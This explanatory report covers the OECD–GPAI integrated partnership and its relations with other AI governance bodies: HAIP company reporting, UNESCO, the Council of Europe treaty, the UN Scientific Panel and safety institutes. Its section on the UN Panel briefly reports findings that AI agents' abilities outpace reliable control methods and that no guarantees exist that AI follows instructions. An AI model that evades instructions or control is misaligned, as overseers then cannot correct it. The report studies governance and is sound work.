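# The OECD–GPAI integrated partnership among other international AI governance bodies

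## What the partnership is and how its rules govern relations with other bodies

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international initiative through which 46 countries and the European Union cooperate on AI policy. Its secretariat is in Paris at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that produces policy analysis and largely non-binding standards. Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). It was a separate initiative with an OECD-hosted secretariat until July 2024, when it merged with the OECD's own work on AI policy. Ministers called the result an "integrated partnership" (the partnership) and kept the GPAI name. According to the OECD (2024), the partnership's common basis is the OECD AI Principles,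 a non-binding recommendation from 2019 that the OECD updated in 2024.

### The bodies around it

Three other organisations write rules or principles for AI. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which includes principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs the questionnaire in which organisations report how they apply the code. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

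Other bodies supply the evidence about the technology. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and several formed an international network in November 2024. The institutes developed alongside the AI summits, a series of government meetings at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit's voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess evidence for member states.

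The UN also runs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states and first met in Geneva in July 2026. An earlier expert group, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, finished its work with a report in September 2024. The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and which is based in Shanghai. It has 29 founding members, according to the Times of Oman's *Oman signs agreement to become founding member of Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026).

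A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern the same issue, with none ranking above the others. Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director, applies the term to AI in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). He thinks such a network is more agile than a single organisation and harder for any one interest to capture, though somewhat incoherent. Because no body in the complex can give the partnership orders or take orders from it, their relations depend on procedural questions of who may join, who may attend meetings, and what wording the members can agree on.

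### Why GPAI merged with the OECD

The immediate cause of the merger was the expiry in December 2023 of a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting GPAI's secretariat. Members spent that year trying to negotiate a replacement and failed. The concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024) records the failure but gives no reasons. Members then agreed a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, and a working group, initially of 18 countries, met five times between January and May to decide what should follow.

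On 7 March the group gave GPAI's Executive Council two options: keep GPAI's governance and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the joint body at that meeting. Settling the details took until 26 June, in part because one member wanted clearer language on equal treatment and control of the budget. Ministers then had two days to comment, and silence would count as approval. They announced the merger in New Delhi on 3–4 July.

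The deadline explains the timing, but not why members preferred the OECD to a secretariat of their own. In December 2023 they had committed to GPAI's "unique and independent identity", a phrase that ministers repeated in the declaration by which GPAI (2024) announced the merger. Wyckoff's explanation, published that September, is that GPAI had lacked a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission.

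Wyckoff points to GPAI's structure, in which two expert centres, in Montreal and Paris, oversaw the working groups. In effect, Canada and France organised all the substantive work, and other members felt little ownership of it. This structure also made funding difficult, because a government can hardly pay another government's research centre. GPAI had also attracted members by promising that contributions would be minimal, in kind or voluntary. As a result, staff turned over often. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

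He regards the confusion over GPAI's mission as the most basic fault. GPAI had begun as a plan for a scientific panel, and experts joined believing they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policy belonged to officials with formal mandates, at places like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts were frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network was producing a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a method for tracking incidents.

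This diagnosis deserves some caution because it comes from a former OECD director and presents the OECD as the solution. The concept note supports part of it, however. It gives the cost of two overlapping secretariats as a reason to merge, and it cut the annual contribution for members outside the OECD from EUR 54,000 to EUR 20,000. OECD countries pay through the organisation's core budget.

### Consensus and equal footing

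The partnership's working body is the Plenary, in which all members meet at least twice a year. It agrees the work programme, admits members and observers, and approves the partnership's publications. The same members meet at ministerial level as the Council, which sets general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings but has no power to make decisions. The Plenary works by consensus, so a single government can block the admission of a country or an observer.

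The need for consensus can also keep a reference to another body out of a declaration. In Belgrade in December 2024, at the first Council meeting after the merger, a participant suggested that the ministers' declaration refer to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The chair answered, with a UNESCO representative present, that the membership was "not fully aligned" on this, according to the meeting record (GPAI, 2025), and the reference was left out. Five months earlier, in New Delhi, ministers had reaffirmed both the OECD and UNESCO recommendations. In the Belgrade declaration, ministers promised closer collaboration with "other international organisations" but named none in that passage (GPAI, 2024).

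This may have limited significance, because the chair stressed that collaboration with UNESCO would continue and the record does not include the names of the proposer or the opponents. But the July text came from GPAI's pre-merger members, while the December text needed the agreement of all 44 countries. A larger membership gives the partnership more weight with other bodies, but it also means more governments can object to a favourable mention of one.

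Members take part on an equal footing, which the concept note defines as "no distinctions or disparities" between them in any aspect of the partnership's operation. India and Brazil, which do not belong to the OECD, therefore have the same say as France over the work programme, new members and observers. This equality applies only within the partnership, which is subject to the OECD's rules of procedure, financial regulations and data protection rules. Once members have approved the partnership's budget, it forms part of the overall OECD budget. Ambassadors of the 38 OECD member countries sit on the OECD Council, which the OECD says "defines and oversees" the organisation's work, but India and Brazil have no vote there.

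The eight members from outside the OECD each pay a fee of EUR 20,000 a year, or EUR 160,000 in total. This is a small fraction of what Wyckoff thinks a body of this kind costs to run. The OECD's core budget covers most of the rest.

### Who can join, and who can only speak

A country that wants to join must meet three conditions, which the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out:

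- It adheres to the OECD AI Principles.
- It shows that it plays an active part in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights, at home and internationally.
- It can nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform the work.

A candidate must also commit to paying the annual fee, and existing members must agree by consensus. They may let the candidate attend meetings while they consider its application. The last step is an exchange of letters between the new member and the OECD.

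Unlike the second and third conditions, the first, adherence to the OECD's standard, leaves no room for judgement. It also matters most for relations with other bodies, because each new member of the partnership must either already adhere to that standard or begin to do so. Adherence to UNESCO's recommendation or the Council of Europe's treaty does not meet the condition.

At the merger, the partnership had 44 member countries: the 38 in the OECD plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The first new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, joined 19 months later, in February 2026. The OECD now puts the total at 46 countries, and the EU also takes part.

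International organisations can take part as observers, who may speak in meetings but have no part in decisions. UNESCO was able to keep its existing observer status, but any other intergovernmental organisation needs the consensus of the members to become an observer. Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community sit in the Plenary on the same terms. They also have places on the Steering Group, while the concept note provides none for intergovernmental organisations, so on paper a business federation has more chance to shape the agenda than UNESCO does.

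The merger also did not create a permanent mechanism for dealing with the UN. In New Delhi, ministers said they looked forward to working with UN agencies "on an ad hoc basis" and spoke of "promoting synergies" with the G7, the Council of Europe and the AI summits. Staff of other international organisations can take part more informally through the partnership's expert community, which has over 500 members. The concept note describes this community as a forum for sharing information with other initiatives.

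### What the partnership can and cannot produce

The concept note allows three types of output: documents, events, and online platforms or databases. The Council can add a ministerial declaration. Current work fits this description closely. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator, a database of AI policies, draws on more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, by the OECD's count. The summary of the February 2026 Council meeting (GPAI, 2026) lists projects including new live data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, a larger catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and an AI Policy Toolkit to help governments choose policies. The partnership is developing the toolkit with countries and organisations outside its membership.

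It isn't always clear whose product the toolkit is. Ministers discussed it in February as a GPAI project, but in June the OECD (2026) listed a pilot of it among the outputs of its own ministerial meeting. An outside body that wants to cooperate will, for most purposes, deal with the same people at the partnership and the OECD secretariat.

None of these outputs is binding. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024), which records the result of EU governments' vote on the Belgrade declaration, lists it under "Approval of non-binding instruments". The partnership cannot make treaties as the Council of Europe can, and it has no inspectors and no right to enter a company or demand its records. Unlike a safety institute, it does not test advanced models; its expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo pilot and scale up applied projects. It can offer other bodies information,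 a shared vocabulary and the agreement of 46 governments on a text, though that agreement is not automatic. The Belgrade meeting ended with a declaration by all the members, but the February 2026 meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, Singapore and Korea.

### Government approval and the independence of experts

The Plenary, which consists of governments, must approve anything that carries the GPAI name. An expert group that criticizes a policy several members have adopted therefore needs approval from a body that includes those members. This probably makes expert groups cautious before any government objects. People outside government had a stronger position before the merger. The Steering Committee, which developed GPAI's work plans, had five government members and six from outside government, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The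 experts' representatives now serve as advisers on the Steering Group and observers in the Plenary.

An annex to the concept note allows experts and the three centres to run projects outside the official work programme and publish them under a separate "affiliated" brand, with its own logo and colours. They must notify the members, who have three weeks to comment on the proposal and on the use of the brand. The Plenary does not have to approve the result.

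This protects the freedom to publish, within limits. The partnership's budget does not fund independent projects, so they need sponsors, and the centres' main sponsors are the governments of Canada, France and Japan. The annex also does not specify what happens if a member's comment is an outright objection. A critical finding published under the affiliated brand lacks the endorsement that would lead other governments, or a UN panel, to treat it as the partnership's view.

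The old arrangement did not serve the experts well either. According to Wyckoff's Brookings essay, they expected to recommend policy, but governments reserved that job for their own officials, which left the experts frustrated and GPAI with few useful outputs. Under the new rules, governments can delay a report, but they have also read and endorsed any report that comes out. That seems a fair exchange for work meant to change policy in ministries. It suits an assessment of AI risks much less well, because the value of that assessment depends on readers believing that no government influenced the findings.

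## Principles, company reporting and treaty law in the G7, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

The G7 and the OECD have persuaded companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to publicly answer a common questionnaire about how they manage the risks of their AI. Neither body can order a company to disclose this information, so the arrangement depends on voluntary cooperation at every step. It is probably the closest working link between the OECD and any other body that writes rules for AI.

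### From the Hiroshima code to company reports

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) began at the G7 summit in May 2023. That December, G7 ministers adopted guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. G7 leaders then endorsed both. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping to develop technical standards (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026).

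The G7 has no secretariat, so it needed another body to follow up on the Hiroshima code of conduct. In March 2024, at Trento, its digital ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code. The G7's working group then called on the OECD to design a way to do this, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It publishes organisations' answers in full, and the first 19 reports appeared that spring.

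The OECD says the partnership's work plans for 2026 include making the framework easier to use and getting more organisations to take part. Through the partnership, India and Brazil therefore have some say over how a G7 commitment works in practice.

The questions fall under seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting openly on AI systems
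- internal governance and handling of incidents
- showing where content comes from
- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests

Version 1 had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. A customer comparing two developers could easily find that their reports covered different things.

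The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see what each means by it. Model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI can each concentrate on the questions that suit their role. Version 2.0 also includes questions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD (2026) said it particularly wanted more small and medium-sized companies to take part.

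### Who reports, and who checks

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 under version 2.0. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have all used the new version. Meta, xAI and Mistral have never filed a report, and Amazon has filed only one, in October 2025. In May the OECD listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0, including Mistral and Amazon. About 20 of them had reported by the end of November. The others have until 15 January 2027 to be included in the OECD's next full analysis.

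The increase from 25 to 35 reports is less impressive than it looks. The G7 wrote its code for organisations developing advanced AI, but the new reports include those of the Paris transport operator, several consultancies and a Korean preparatory school. Ten of the 35 reports come from France, which held the G7 presidency this year, whereas no French organisation reported in 2025. This suggests participation depends heavily on how hard the host government recruits organisations.

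The framework is open only to organisations in OECD countries, partnership members and other places that adhere to the OECD AI Principles. This excludes China's developers and organisations from 13 countries in the HAIP Friends Group, a set of governments that have endorsed the process. Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to admit the whole group, which includes Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

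In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD undertook to check that an organisation comes from an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links. The secretariat does not assess the substance of the answers. An organisation that completes a report can appear under the "HAIP Brand" with its name and logo, but the OECD stresses that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

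Under the pilot's rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page for knowingly giving false information, acting contrary to its report or letting more than a year pass without a new one. However, the rules do not make anyone responsible for finding false statements, so a journalist, a former employee or a regulator would probably have to find them first.

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's analysis of 20 of the first year's reports, summarised what companies claimed. The OECD's press release, which a chamber of commerce reposted as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, credited many organisations, including Google, with increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating and reducing risks. Bogen and colleagues looked for evidence behind the claims in nearly the same set of reports and found little. Companies described safety evaluations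 but rarely gave error rates or test results, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the leading model developers linked to their own policy documents instead of answering directly.

Version 2.0 should fix much of the difficulty in comparing reports, but it does not help with verifying them, since ticked boxes are no easier to check than written answers.

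### What the new reports show about AI agents

The OECD has begun to publish findings from the 31 reports it received between June and September. Twenty-six came from organisations that build or deploy AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of these organisations report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they address agents when managing risk over a system's life.

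Only eight assess the whole system, meaning the model together with the tools, data and other systems it can reach. This matters because much of the risk from an agent comes from its connections. A model that drafts emails can do far less harm than the same model with access to a company's payment system. The eight include a business with a handful of staff, so cost alone can't explain why others have not described such an assessment.

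These figures are based on what organisations chose to write, so a company that assesses its agents thoroughly but describes the work badly is counted as not assessing them, and one that exaggerates is counted as careful. The organisations also volunteered to report and are probably more attentive to risk than developers that have never reported. Even so, no other international body has put the same questions about agents to this many organisations and published the answers by name.

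### The Évian summit and a possible rival

The G7's leaders have shown little interest in HAIP lately. The texts from their June 2026 meeting at Évian, held less than three weeks after the launch of version 2.0, did not mention it, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The omission is hard to attribute to a lack of interest in AI governance, because the leaders did agree on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026).

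AI executives at the summit discussed a different way to pursue it, through an international forum that would set standards for advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had floated the idea of such a forum, which the United States might lead. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which he once chaired. OpenAI staff described broad agreement in the room, but they had an interest in presenting the idea as popular.

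Such a forum could still draw companies and governments away from the OECD's framework, because it might help secure continued access to American AI, whereas a HAIP report earns a company a logo on a web page. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. Other governments at Évian were worried about losing access to American AI, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters he hoped common standards would help preserve it.

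The two schemes could coexist, since a standards forum would need information from developers and the OECD already collects some. But the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, and it will have little reason to promote a Japanese initiative with an OECD secretariat if it can lead a forum of its own.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and the OECD AI Principles

Neither UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI nor the OECD AI Principles are binding. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, while the Principles had 47 adherents, including the EU, when the OECD updated them in May 2024. The difference in commitment is smaller than these figures suggest, because UNESCO adopts a recommendation for its whole membership at once, whereas a country outside the OECD must choose to adhere to the Principles.

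The OECD and UNESCO texts also differ in scope. The OECD's is short, with five principles for those who develop and use AI and five recommendations to governments. It covers matters such as human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and leaves most of the detail to national policy. UNESCO's has four values, ten principles and 11 policy areas, including the environment, gender, culture and education. Governments also agreed in the UNESCO text that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, a commitment with no equivalent in the OECD Principles. The OECD Principles' brevity has probably helped them spread, since a government can build almost any AI policy on them, but it also means that adherence reveals less about what that government will forbid.

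The OECD follows up on its Principles with an index that assesses countries' progress in implementing them and an AI Policy Toolkit that helps governments map their existing policies, choose priorities and look up what others have done. For its readiness assessments, UNESCO works in the country with the government and local experts to examine laws, the economy, research, infrastructure and social conditions, and produces a national report with recommendations. A ministry with few AI specialists may find such an assessment more helpful than a place in an index. The toolkit is more like UNESCO's assessments, and a government could reasonably wonder which to use first.

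The United States will leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026 but remains a member of the OECD and of the partnership. It was outside UNESCO when the Recommendation was adopted, rejoined in 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would withdraw again. The withdrawal does not change the Recommendation's text, but from January 2027 the country that is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will have no vote on how UNESCO follows it up. Discussions that need American participation are therefore likely to move to the OECD and the partnership.

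### What a treaty adds

The Council of Europe's convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. A state that joins must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also require assessments of risks and impacts, and ensure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get information, challenge decisions and complain to an authority. A Conference of the Parties will review what each state has done. A state that failed to meet these obligations would be in breach of international law, whereas falling behind on the OECD's index can embarrass a government but has no such legal consequence.

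The duties leave governments considerable discretion, however. According to the Council of Europe, a party can apply the treaty's provisions directly to private companies in general or take "other measures" to the same end. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research and development.

The treaty's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's, which brings non-binding OECD work into binding law. Article 2 uses almost the same words that the OECD adopted in November 2023, describing a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU AI Act has a very similar definition. A government that has built its law on the OECD's wording can therefore ratify the treaty without redefining AI.

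The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and takes effect about three months later. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no other ratification in late October. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three required member-state ratifications are still missing.

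Twenty states and the EU have signed the convention. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) says that 46 member states and 36 others had signed, but the treaty record shows 11 signatures on the day it was published. All 46 members of the Council took part in drafting the convention, which may have caused the confusion.

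Ratification changes little in practice for the EU, which declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through its existing AI Act. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies directly. The treaty would add the most in countries that have no general AI law, but none of the signatories in that group has ratified it.

### Anchors and hooks

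*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report from the partnership's Montreal centre, describes companies that do not know which of the many principles, frameworks and standards should guide them. One response is to write a single global rulebook, and another is to accept that there will be many texts and work out how they connect.

The idea of "anchors and hooks" belongs to the second approach. An anchor is an instrument that provides a base, such as a definition or a set of principles, and a hook is one that attaches to it and adds something more specific. Tanner, Belle and colleagues set out the scheme in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026), a briefing and summary of an expert discussion. An instrument can be both: in their example, the HAIP framework is an anchor for more detailed risk management tools and a hook when it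 is connected to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

Participants in the discussion saw the OECD AI Principles and the OECD's definition of AI as among the closest things to a universal anchor. They also warned of "anchor inflation", where too many instruments count as foundations and the label no longer helps anyone decide where to start.

This warning seems to apply to HAIP too. The OECD definition is an anchor in a strong sense because the drafters of a treaty and a major law built on it. It is harder to find a law or treaty that would need rewriting if the G7 dropped the HAIP framework. For now, HAIP is better described as a link between the OECD Principles and EU law, with a looser connection to the latter.

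### A company that reports under HAIP and sells in the EU

A Japanese company that trains a general-purpose AI model and offers it to customers in Europe must comply with the AI Act even if it has filed a complete HAIP 2.0 report. The OECD says on the page where it publishes these reports that they do not count as compliance with the Act. The company must still prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a policy on EU copyright law, publish a summary of its training data and appoint a representative in the EU.

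If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. The company can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (confusingly shortened to "GPAI" in EU documents) or by meeting the same requirements in another way.

The EU code is more specific than HAIP about internal governance. In a HAIP report, a company can describe its arrangements as it sees fit, whereas one of the code's commitments requires it to assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility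 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

The EU can also require the company to answer questions. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. If the company also sells a high-risk application, such as software for choosing job candidates, it will have further duties from December 2027, which the EU postponed by 16 months.

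Some of the work that goes into a HAIP report can also help a company meet EU requirements. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the HAIP questionnaire with the AI Act and the code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, it found that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements and that 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the total, align with them strongly or partly. Because the comparison starts from the questionnaire, it does not show what share of the EU's requirements a HAIP report would cover.

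In practice, a company that has prepared its evidence for the EU's AI Office can reuse much of it for the OECD, while one that starts with the OECD will still have most of the detailed work for the AI Office to do. The HAIP report offers such a company publicity, because customers and competitors in every country can read it, whereas much of what the company gives the AI Office stays confidential.

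## Scientific assessment and model testing by the AI summits, safety institutes and UN panel

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. By the time the proposal became GPAI, the emphasis had moved from scientific assessment to practical tools. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments backed a separate international report on the science of AI safety, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel.

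The IPCC was an awkward model for AI. Its assessments take six to seven years, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and an AI report that took that long would describe obsolete systems. Climate scientists can also use large datasets and complex models to predict outcomes, but a post on the OECD's AI blog, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, points out that AI researchers have no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting and that experts' estimates of when AI will reach a given level of performance can differ by decades.

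### Three groups of experts

| | Partnership's expert community | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Over 500 people, including members' nominees | Over 100 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 40 people, appointed by UN member states from the Secretary-General's shortlist |
| Who approves the text | The Plenary, for anything under the GPAI name | The writers | The Panel, though any role for governments is unclear |
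| Subject | Topics in the work programme that governments agree | Capabilities, risks and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts in seven areas |
| Policy recommendations | Can contribute to policy advice | None | None |

The UK government commissioned and published the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The first full edition, from January 2025, had an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, but its writers had full discretion over the content. The OECD could therefore advise on that report but not block it, whereas a single member government can block a GPAI publication.

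Posts on the OECD's blog now cite the summit report. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, by Lee Tiedrich (July 2026), refers to its finding that tests of AI often fail to predict real-world performance. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in December by Tiedrich and two co-authors, draws on it for the gaps in evidence about risks. The posts express the writers' own views, not the OECD's. The summit report is the kind of assessment that Canada and France first wanted from GPAI.

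### The UN Panel's first report

The UN Scientific Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first UN Global Dialogue. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, told a UN press conference that the panel's members had started only in February and had written the report in about six weeks. The report's figures only go up to May.

The seven areas range from the science of AI to economics, human rights and child safety. Tanner and colleagues highlight the Panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The Panel also found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. Bengio, the other co-chair, told reporters that there were no known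 technical guarantees that AI would follow instructions or laws.

Ressa described the report as the minimum on which the members agreed, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", so governments should not be reassured by what it leaves out.

The Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. At the press conference, just after the US government had lifted its suspension of two Anthropic models, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that the report could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy.

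That is a reasonable position for a panel that serves 193 governments, but another body must turn its findings into proposals. The co-chairs leave this to the Global Dialogue. The OECD is better equipped to do it because it has a policy database and toolkit.

The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). Before then, the Panel plans to publish shorter briefs, including one on how well governance instruments work. That brief will test the co-chairs' position, because it is hard to show that one instrument works better than another without in effect recommending it.

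### The Panel's independence

Governments disagreed over the Panel's independence while negotiating its creation. According to CFR, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Wealthier countries opposed any channel for government influence.

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and that nobody has made clear whether they can filter the UN Panel's text in a similar way. The Panel's secretariat sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate. The Panel's first report names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund founded with technology wealth, but gives no amounts or conditions. It also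 contains no declarations of individual members' interests.

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its methods, its members' interests and its disagreements, and they want pooled funding that no single government can tie to a particular output. They do not claim that any funder or government has captured the Panel. They are also not hostile to the idea of such a panel, and one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN Advisory Body that recommended creating it.

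Their case is most convincing on how the report handles disagreement among scientists. The Panel's mandate is to document where scientists agree and disagree, but the report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point". That caveat is hard to reconcile with Ressa's description of a minimum that everyone accepted, and a minister cannot tell from it which points the experts disputed.

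They also object that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems and doesn't explain why. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began ten days after publication, makes the emphasis easier to defend but doesn't explain how the Panel chose its priorities.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants saw international forums converging on a similar set of risks, partly because of these two assessments. Both cover disruption to jobs, biosecurity and threats to personal autonomy. Bengio led both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had led them, although he is only one of many experts behind each.

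In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, written in another capacity with Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), he does recommend changes to how governments run the summits. The division between evidence and advice therefore applies to the Panel's publications but not to everything its members write.

### What came of the UN–OECD agreement

On 22 September 2024, during its Summit of the Future in New York, the UN announced "enhanced collaboration" with the OECD (UN, 2024). The two organisations would focus on regular, evidence-based assessments of AI's risks and opportunities, drawing on their networks and existing work (OECD, 2024). The announcement included no budget, timetable or joint publication.

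The results look modest. The OECD's page about its input to UN work on AI lists no joint assessment. It lists only two submissions, one to the UN Advisory Body in March 2024, six months before the announcement, and one in April 2026 on the themes and structure of the Global Dialogue. It also lists four resources that the UN Panel's report mentions: the OECD's AI index, its incident monitor, its policy observatory and GPAI.

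The UN Panel cites material that the OECD supplies, which brings OECD data to governments outside the partnership. But the material is on public websites, so the Panel could have cited it without any agreement.

### Who tests models and who records incidents

Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN Panel for relying on evidence from AI developers while warning that developers assess their own systems. AI safety institutes can provide some independent evidence by running their own tests, but they depend on companies for access to the systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

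The US government may be moving some of this work away from CAISI. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but the Treasury and two security agencies take the lead, and CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the new arrangement will connect to CAISI's testing. If it does not, CAISI will probably have less to share with institutes abroad.

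The institutes' network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the name in December 2025, when Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network concentrates on testing methods. In Seoul in July 2026, its members marked the completion of their first best-practice guide, intended for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice: define what a test is for, choose suitable benchmarks, keep conditions comparable, draw out the model's full abilities and log the results. Comparable conditions matter because a model may do much better with more computing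 time or better tools. Without common methods, two institutes could reach different conclusions about the same model and not know why.

The OECD is not a member of the network, and the announcements from December 2025 and July 2026 give it no role. But all of the network's ten members except Kenya also take part in the partnership, so these governments can carry ideas between the two if the officials they send to each talk to one another.

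The partnership's work in this area includes incident definitions, a monitor and a catalogue of tools. Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property, a breach of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Common definitions let governments compare their records. The updated HAIP reporting framework comes with efforts to promote the OECD's incident taxonomy.

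The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories and uses AI to classify them. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these stories into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety and health, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. A theme's share may rise because the harm has become more common or only because editors find it more interesting. The monitor also misses failures that companies keep secret.

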